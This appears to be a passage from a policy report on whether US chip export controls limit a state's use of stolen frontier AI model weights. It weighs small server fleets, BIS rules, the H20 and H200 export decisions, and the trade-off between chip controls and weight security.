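This result depends on extra inference continuing to help. That is most plausible for work that software can check, or work that the free model can already do but sometimes gets wrong. For translating documents or writing summaries, the free model may be good enough without extra inference, in which case the theft adds little.

A short lead is also worth little when the work is slow. A ten-year weapons programme gains at most four months with a better model before the free one catches up. It might use those months well, but they are a small part of the design work and an even smaller part of the programme. An intelligence service facing a crisis next week can't wait four months, so it might value the same lead highly.

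The theft adds even less if China's military can use unreleased Chinese models. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot may have better models than the ones they have released, and the government could ask for them. A state without strong AI companies would have only released models as an alternative to the stolen one.

### Unreleased models and new abilities

Estimates of the lag normally start from a closed model's release. If a developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and free models catch up four months after the release, a thief who steals it at the start of internal use gets a ten-month lead. Anthropic didn't plan to release its "Model 2" at all, for example, so that model's lead might last longer than public estimates suggest. By the calculation above, a ten-month lead would be equivalent to about 15.5 times as much inference, so a free model would need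 about 145 more servers to match ten running the stolen one. Theft may therefore be much easier to justify for an unreleased model than for one on sale.

A lag of a few months can also matter a lot if the newer model can do something that older ones can't. For example, only Mythos Preview could at first complete AISI's 32-step attack. Extra inference might have helped the next best model finish, but many more attempts at a step it couldn't do might all have failed.

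Elite cyber units have the most to gain from getting the ability early. A small fleet might run a campaign like GTG-1002 in about four days in the middle case, so even a four-month lead would leave time for many such campaigns before the free models caught up. Even after that, a unit could keep its access to the networks it had already entered. Defenders might have the new model too, but would still need time to repair their systems.

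Weapons advice could work the same way if a new model solved a design problem that had held up a programme for years. There is no public evidence that any model has done this. A free model would probably solve the problem a few months later, so the programme might not lose much by waiting.

A free model, even a better one, is no substitute for the model an American agency uses when a state wants to predict how the agency's systems will behave. The state needs a copy of the agency's model, or something very like it, because it wants to find that model's particular mistakes.

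The lag may not stay at four months. Chinese developers could stop publishing their best models, or US companies could become better at preventing distillation. Chip controls may also affect the lag, because training a leading model takes far more than eighty chips. According to The Wire China, Epoch AI looked at 130 language models that came out in China from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had used Western hardware to train more than 90% of them. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's AI companies would also slow the PLA, since it uses their models. If they are right, chip controls may leave the military with a worse model even if they can't stop it from getting eighty chips. But a wider gap between free and closed models would also increase the incentive to steal the closed ones.

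## What US chip export controls were meant to limit

If a state can get much of what it wants from a stolen model with eighty chips, chip controls may fail to achieve one of US officials' aims. Officials have described those aims differently over the years, beginning with limiting military and intelligence uses. The argument about total computing power came later, mostly from researchers outside the government.

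### The purposes stated in 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes the US rules on chip exports. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and it planned to refuse most applications. According to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to make faster and more accurate military decisions, improve calculations for nuclear weapons and missiles, and monitor its citizens. The bureau wanted to restrict China's access to computing for nuclear weapons development, intelligence collection and analysis, and surveillance.

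Alan Estevez, who led the Bureau of Industry and Security at the time, said the aim was to keep sensitive technology with military applications away from China's "military, intelligence, and security services" (from the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022).

The original reasons for the controls therefore included intelligence analysis and weapons design, which both seem possible on a small fleet. But the bureau, which issued the controls the month before ChatGPT came out, was probably thinking of much heavier computing than a few dozen people asking a model questions. Its nuclear example was the computing needed to simulate explosions, and its surveillance example was the processing of "huge amounts of data".

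In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that it had imposed the earlier controls because military and intelligence services could use "even small quantities" of advanced chips to improve their capabilities. The 2022 statement of purposes doesn't mention small quantities, so this explanation may be partly hindsight, but it does fit the original policy of refusing most licences.

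If the bureau meant this literally, it had already thought of low-volume uses and was trying to prevent them. The objection to the controls is then that no export control is likely to stop every batch of eighty chips, rather than that the controls have the wrong aim.

### The exception for small orders

The January 2025 rule extended the licence requirement worldwide. The bureau mainly wanted to keep the largest clusters of chips, and the weights of the most advanced models, in places where China was unlikely to get them. It exempted small orders to avoid holding up ordinary purchases.

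The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) allowed each buyer 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" a year without a licence. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary of the rule, equates 790 million of these units with about 50,000 high-end chips. At 15,800 units per chip, each buyer could get about 1,700 chips a year, enough for 21 small fleets.

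The same figure of 1,700 appears in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to be smaller, and mentioned universities and medical institutions buying chips for "clearly innocuous purposes".

The exception did not apply to Macau or to the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Companies with headquarters or a parent company in any of these places could not use it either, wherever they operated.

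US officials considered the 1,700 chips allowed under the exception low-risk for buyers other than China, because that was far too few to train a leading model. They kept the strict rules for China, and in the same document repeated that even small quantities were dangerous there. These positions are consistent if the danger depends on who has the chips.

Exporters had to tell the bureau in advance about any shipment of 3.2 million units, or roughly 200 chips. They could ship eighty chips without advance notice, though they still had to send the bureau the buyer's signed statement within 30 days. A single dishonest buyer could therefore have acquired enough chips for a small fleet and passed them on before the bureau knew of the sale. A thief in a country without an embargo could have bought the chips legally, so this rule would hardly have limited a low-volume use there.

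The exception had little time to make a difference, because companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025 and the Trump administration dropped it that month. The *AI Diffusion Rule* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to fall below the limits in the earlier rules. In spring 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that those limits dated from a time when inference mattered much less. The H20 was slow at training, but 20% faster at inference than the banned H100. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion.

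The institute thought the orders were probably illegal, because a separate rule banned using the chips in a Chinese "supercomputer". It calculated that a cluster counted as a supercomputer once it had about 2,700 H20s. That was a good argument against an order of 1.3 million chips, but a small fleet would have only 3% of the chips needed to trigger the ban.

The US government soon took the same view and told Nvidia that H20 exports broke the supercomputer rule. RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reports that Nvidia had to take a $5.5 billion charge. Within months, the government cleared the H20 for sale again.

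In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had concluded that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow China's efforts to make its own. In January the bureau began reviewing each licence application individually instead of normally refusing them.

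The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. For each type of chip, the exporter may send China and Macau no more than half as many as it has sold for use in the United States. The exporter must show that the exports won't delay American orders, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Sales to military users remain illegal. The bureau wrote that the conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply.

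This aim differs from the one in 2022. A country can stay well behind the United States in total computing power and still have thousands of times as many chips as a weapons laboratory needs to run a stolen model.

By May 2026 the US government had approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, which does not specify whether the limit applied to each company or to all ten combined. The Chinese government then held up most of the purchases because it wanted companies to use Chinese chips. In November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters figures cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

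| Quantity | Chips | Small fleets |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's yearly allowance under the 2025 exception | 1,700 | 21 |
| H20s that would count as a supercomputer | 2,700 | 34 |
| H200s at one large Chinese internet company | 10,000 | 125 |
| H200 purchases approved by May 2026 | 75,000 or more | 940 or more |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 7,500 |
| H20s on order in spring 2025 | 1.3 million | 16,000 |

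On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, and did not explain why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that it had sold $2.4 billion of these chips there in the previous quarter. That would be about 39,000 chips at $61,500 each, the price Northwestern Polytechnical University paid for its H200s.

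The US government issued rules against selling advanced chips to foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The rules could make it harder for a model thief to rent servers abroad, which was already risky.

The H200 sales are hard to reconcile with the view that even small quantities of chips are dangerous. The bureau may have trusted its checks to keep the chips away from China's military. But the Chinese government could probably persuade an internet company with 10,000 chips to lend it eighty, and an American inspector might not notice.

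### Heim's factory and the "10x more AI workers"

Lennart Heim of RAND has made the best-known case for judging the controls by total computing power. He explained the basic idea in *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations*, a ChinaTalk discussion (Welch and Schneider, 2023). A hacker who steals data or an algorithm makes a copy, and the owner can keep using the original. But while a chip is running one person's program, nobody else can use that computing power.

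Two years later he compared chips to factory equipment in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many units or try as many new products as a rival with ten factories. Likewise, China could train a few models as good as America's but have too few chips to use them throughout its economy.

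Heim also describes AI systems as virtual employees. He estimates that the United States has roughly ten times as much computing power as China, which would let it employ "10x more AI workers". His chart shows the US with 77% of the total and China with 12%, a ratio of about 6.4. Either ratio supports his general point, but the difference is large enough to affect any estimate of how much the controls achieve.

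He was writing about Chinese developers catching up. The reasoning applies just as well to theft, which gives the thief an equally good model but no additional chips.

Heim concedes that export controls are not "absolute barriers". He argues that they impose costs and have slowed China's progress, but that China can still find enough chips for individual high-priority projects. He had in mind the training of leading models. DeepSeek reported using about 2,000 chips to train V3. Heim doesn't discuss low-volume uses, but if the controls can't prevent a project of that size, they are even less likely to stop one that needs eighty chips.

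His count of AI workers also treats all of them as equally useful, which is reasonable for an economy with millions of similar jobs. But an intelligence service might get more from one session that finds a hidden missile site than from a million that answer customers' emails.

### A thief that still falls behind

The AI Futures Project is a non-profit group that forecasts AI development. In the scenario behind its *Why America Wins*, China steals finished model weights and algorithmic secrets from American companies but remains three to six months behind through 2028.

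The project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. It imagines China putting two thirds of its share, or 10% of the world total, into a single national effort. The leading American developer would still have more computing power, with 15–20% of the world total.

Stolen models don't close the gap, because AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. In the project's model, AI systems increase the supply of research talent a thousandfold, with each one as productive as the best human researchers. But progress becomes only 25 times as fast, because they don't have enough computing power to test all their ideas. A thief with fewer chips would benefit even less from the same AI researchers.

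This is a forecast about who will have the best AI, and nobody can yet check its assumptions about automated research. It doesn't estimate what China's intelligence services or weapons designers could do with a stolen model while China was behind. If the stolen model is good enough to help design a warhead, a three-month lag may matter little to the weapons designers. The project mentions that China could use advanced chips to develop narrow military AI, but only as another reason to enforce the controls.

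### Whether small numbers of chips matter

In the 2023 discussion, the host, Jordan Schneider, asked whether China could smuggle in enough chips to get around the controls. He set aside work with serious security implications, such as "having 2,000 GPUs model a nuclear weapon", and asked about training runs costing $500 billion. Heim answered that such runs would take a lot of chips. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, added that even 10,000 chips do not make a data centre, and data centres are large buildings that satellites can see.

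Neither guest discussed the 2,000-chip example, so we can't infer that they thought the controls would fail to prevent it. Schneider was also talking about physics simulation, not running a language model. Still, the exchange shows how easily a discussion of total computing power can omit the uses that worried the bureau in 2022. The satellites Miller mentioned would not help with a small fleet, because it fits in one room of an ordinary building.

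In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that there had been "very few shipments" of H200s to China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, replied in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) that small numbers still matter. It argues that the Chinese military could use each chip directly, and that even limited sales relieve pressure on companies close to the military while China develops its own chips.

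FDD doesn't explain what the military would do with such small lots, but estimates of how much work ten servers can do make its warning more plausible. A stolen model would make it more plausible still, because the same chips could then run a better model than any the military could download.

But the warning also makes the controls look less effective. Suppose a military tries to get 100,000 chips and the controls stop 99% of them. That would be a great success if the goal were to limit total computing, but a failure if eighty chips are dangerous, because the remaining 1,000 are enough for twelve small fleets. Even if the controls stopped 99.9%, enough chips for one small fleet would get through.

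### Three claims about chips and theft

People who say that chip controls still matter after a theft may mean any of these things:

1. A stolen model is useless without many chips.
2. Controls limit the total benefit of the theft.
3. Controls make every use of the stolen model more expensive.

A single valuable low-volume use would disprove the claim that a stolen model is useless without many chips. Heim doesn't make this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with his statement that China can supply its most important projects. The AI Futures Project says only that theft would not let China catch up. But someone who treats a shortage of chips as a reason not to worry much about stolen weights may be assuming that the weights are useless without many chips.

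Chip export controls may still limit the total benefit from a stolen model even if some uses need only a few running copies. But they may limit it much less if those uses account for a large share of the total value.

Suppose export controls leave the thief with a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have. It still gets the full benefit of the uses that need only a few running copies. Its benefit from the other uses might fall in proportion to its chips, to 10% of what it would have been. If the thief can give up the least useful work first, it might keep more. For example, it would keep about 32% if the benefit grew with the square root of the number of chips.

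| Share of value from low-volume uses | Thief's benefit if value is proportional to chips | Thief's benefit if returns diminish |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 38 |
| 50% | 55 | 66 |
| 90% | 91 | 93 |

If low-volume uses make up only 10% of the value, the controls deny the thief between 62 and 81 of the 100. If they make up 90%, the controls deny it less than ten, even though the thief has lost nine tenths of its chips. Counting servers or AI workers doesn't show which row is closest to the truth, because the number of tokens a task takes is a poor measure of the result's value to a government.

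Whether the controls worked also depends on who is judging, even if everyone agrees on the number of chips. A finance ministry might see most of AI's value in a more productive economy, while a general might see most of it in a few successful operations.

Even if a stolen model has many uses that need only a few copies, export controls could still make every use more expensive, but the extra cost may be too small to matter. The AI Futures Project estimates that computing costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. At Northwestern Polytechnical's price, eighty H200s cost about $4.9 million. If that price includes a 60% premium, the controls added about $1.8 million. That amount might discourage a criminal group but would do little to discourage a nuclear power.

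The delay caused by export controls may matter more than the added expense. Costello estimates that the Chinese military took about a year to adapt to the controls, so controls on small quantities of chips work best against a state that has not yet arranged a way to run a model when it decides to steal one.

### If the tasks get bigger

Defenders of the controls can reply that low-volume uses will come to need more computing. Ord's argument about inference supports this, as does the Institute for Progress's observation that recent models can use vast amounts of computing to improve their reasoning. A question that takes one server a few seconds today might occupy ten servers for a day in a few years.

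In the earlier example, thirty weapons designers who each asked five very hard questions a week needed 31 chips in the middle case, or about 38% of a small fleet. They would need 310 chips if every question took ten times as much computing, and 3,100 if it took a hundred times as much.

The designers' work would then no longer be low-volume. But 310 chips is less than a fifth of what the 2025 exception allowed one buyer to order in a year, and 3,100 is less than a third of the H200s that individual Chinese internet companies have each reportedly obtained. China could still supply enough chips for the work, though many other countries could not. The designers would need more chips than three of those companies have together only if their needs grew roughly a thousandfold, to about 31,000 chips.

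The stolen model may not be able to use that much computing well. Once the model had solved the mathematics problems within its ability, extra attempts solved few more, and stolen weights stay the same after the theft. Larger tasks will probably come mostly with newer models, which the thief doesn't have. If so, the growth of inference helps the developer more than it hinders the thief. The developer's next model might solve a problem by working for a week on a thousand chips, while the stolen model stops improving its answer after an hour.

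This advantage matters in a contest between the two sides, such as a search for flaws in the same software, but much less to a weapons designer who only needs an answer that the older model can give.

The reply is strongest for work that agents can check automatically and that has no natural end. A cyber service that starts with 30 important networks might move on to 3,000 and let the agents work longer on each. With 100 times as many targets and ten times as many tokens per target, it would need a thousand times as much computing power. Export controls could then limit how far the service expands, but they would not have prevented its first campaign.

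### If the fleet competes for scarce chips

Even eighty chips have other uses, and a country under export controls has fewer to spare. Any chips it gives a secret unit must come from a company, a university or another part of the military. The controls would therefore make every low-volume use require some sacrifice elsewhere.

That is true, but the cost seems very small for China. Heim estimates that the chips Huawei obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a proxy company gave China as much computing power as about a million H100s. Eighty H100s would be 1/12,500 of that. The government could take them from whichever user would miss them least, perhaps a company that uses them to choose which advertisements to display. At the rental prices in Chinese university contracts, eighty chips are worth about $1 million a year to such users.

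A chip shortage may even protect the uses that worry the bureau most. A government with too few chips will give them to its most important projects, and a weapons laboratory with a stolen model is likely to be among them. The AI Futures Project assumes that China could gather two thirds of its AI chips into one national effort, and a government able to do that could easily set aside eighty chips for such a laboratory.

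Competition for chips becomes more serious as the number of small fleets grows. A hundred secret units with one fleet each would need 8,000 chips, fewer than one of the large internet companies has. A thousand units would need 80,000, or 8% of the computing in Heim's estimate. At that scale, other users would notice the loss, and the government would struggle to keep the theft secret because so many people would be using the stolen model.

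A smaller state could have to choose between uses for its chips much sooner. If it has only 400 suitable chips, a use that needs 80 takes a fifth of them, and the military, the intelligence service and the country's only AI laboratory may all want the same ones. Export controls could therefore limit even a use this small, especially if the country can't make its own chips.

### What weight security can do

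If protecting the weights prevents the theft, the state can't run the closed model at all, however few chips a use needs. Chip controls mainly limit uses that need many chips and do little against those that need few.

The bureau recognised that it needed to control model weights as well as chips. Its January 2025 rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, and set security conditions for storing them there. The bureau explained that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". A licence requirement wouldn't stop a thief, so the security conditions were the part of the rule most likely to prevent theft, but they ended along with the rest of it.

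The value of each measure depends on how the state would use the model. In the earlier example, a state has a 60% chance of stealing a model worth 100 to it, and better security would cut that chance to 30%. Chip controls would leave the state with a tenth of the chips it wants, which would cut its benefit from uses that need many copies to a tenth.

| Share of value from low-volume uses | Neither measure | Chip controls only | Better security only | Both |
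|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 11 | 30 | 6 |
| 50% | 60 | 33 | 30 | 17 |
| 90% | 60 | 55 | 30 | 27 |

Each number is the state's expected benefit. Chip controls reduce it more than halving the chance of theft does if most of the value comes from large-scale uses, but much less if most comes from low-volume uses. The probabilities are invented, and nobody knows how much a given improvement in security would reduce a determined state's chance of stealing the model.

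Security is worthwhile even if it only delays a theft. If free models catch up four months after a closed model's release, a thief who needs three months to steal the model gets only about a month's lead. Delay is worth more when the target is an unreleased model, which has a longer lead.

Once a model has been stolen, security no longer protects it at all. Chip controls fail more gradually, since a smuggler who brings in a thousand chips has not brought in a million. They are therefore a useful backup against large-scale uses of a stolen model.

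Neither measure does much when an open-weight model is good enough for the task. The bureau deliberately left open-weight models out of its 2025 rule, and better security at OpenAI or Anthropic would hinder a military only in tasks where those companies' models are clearly better.
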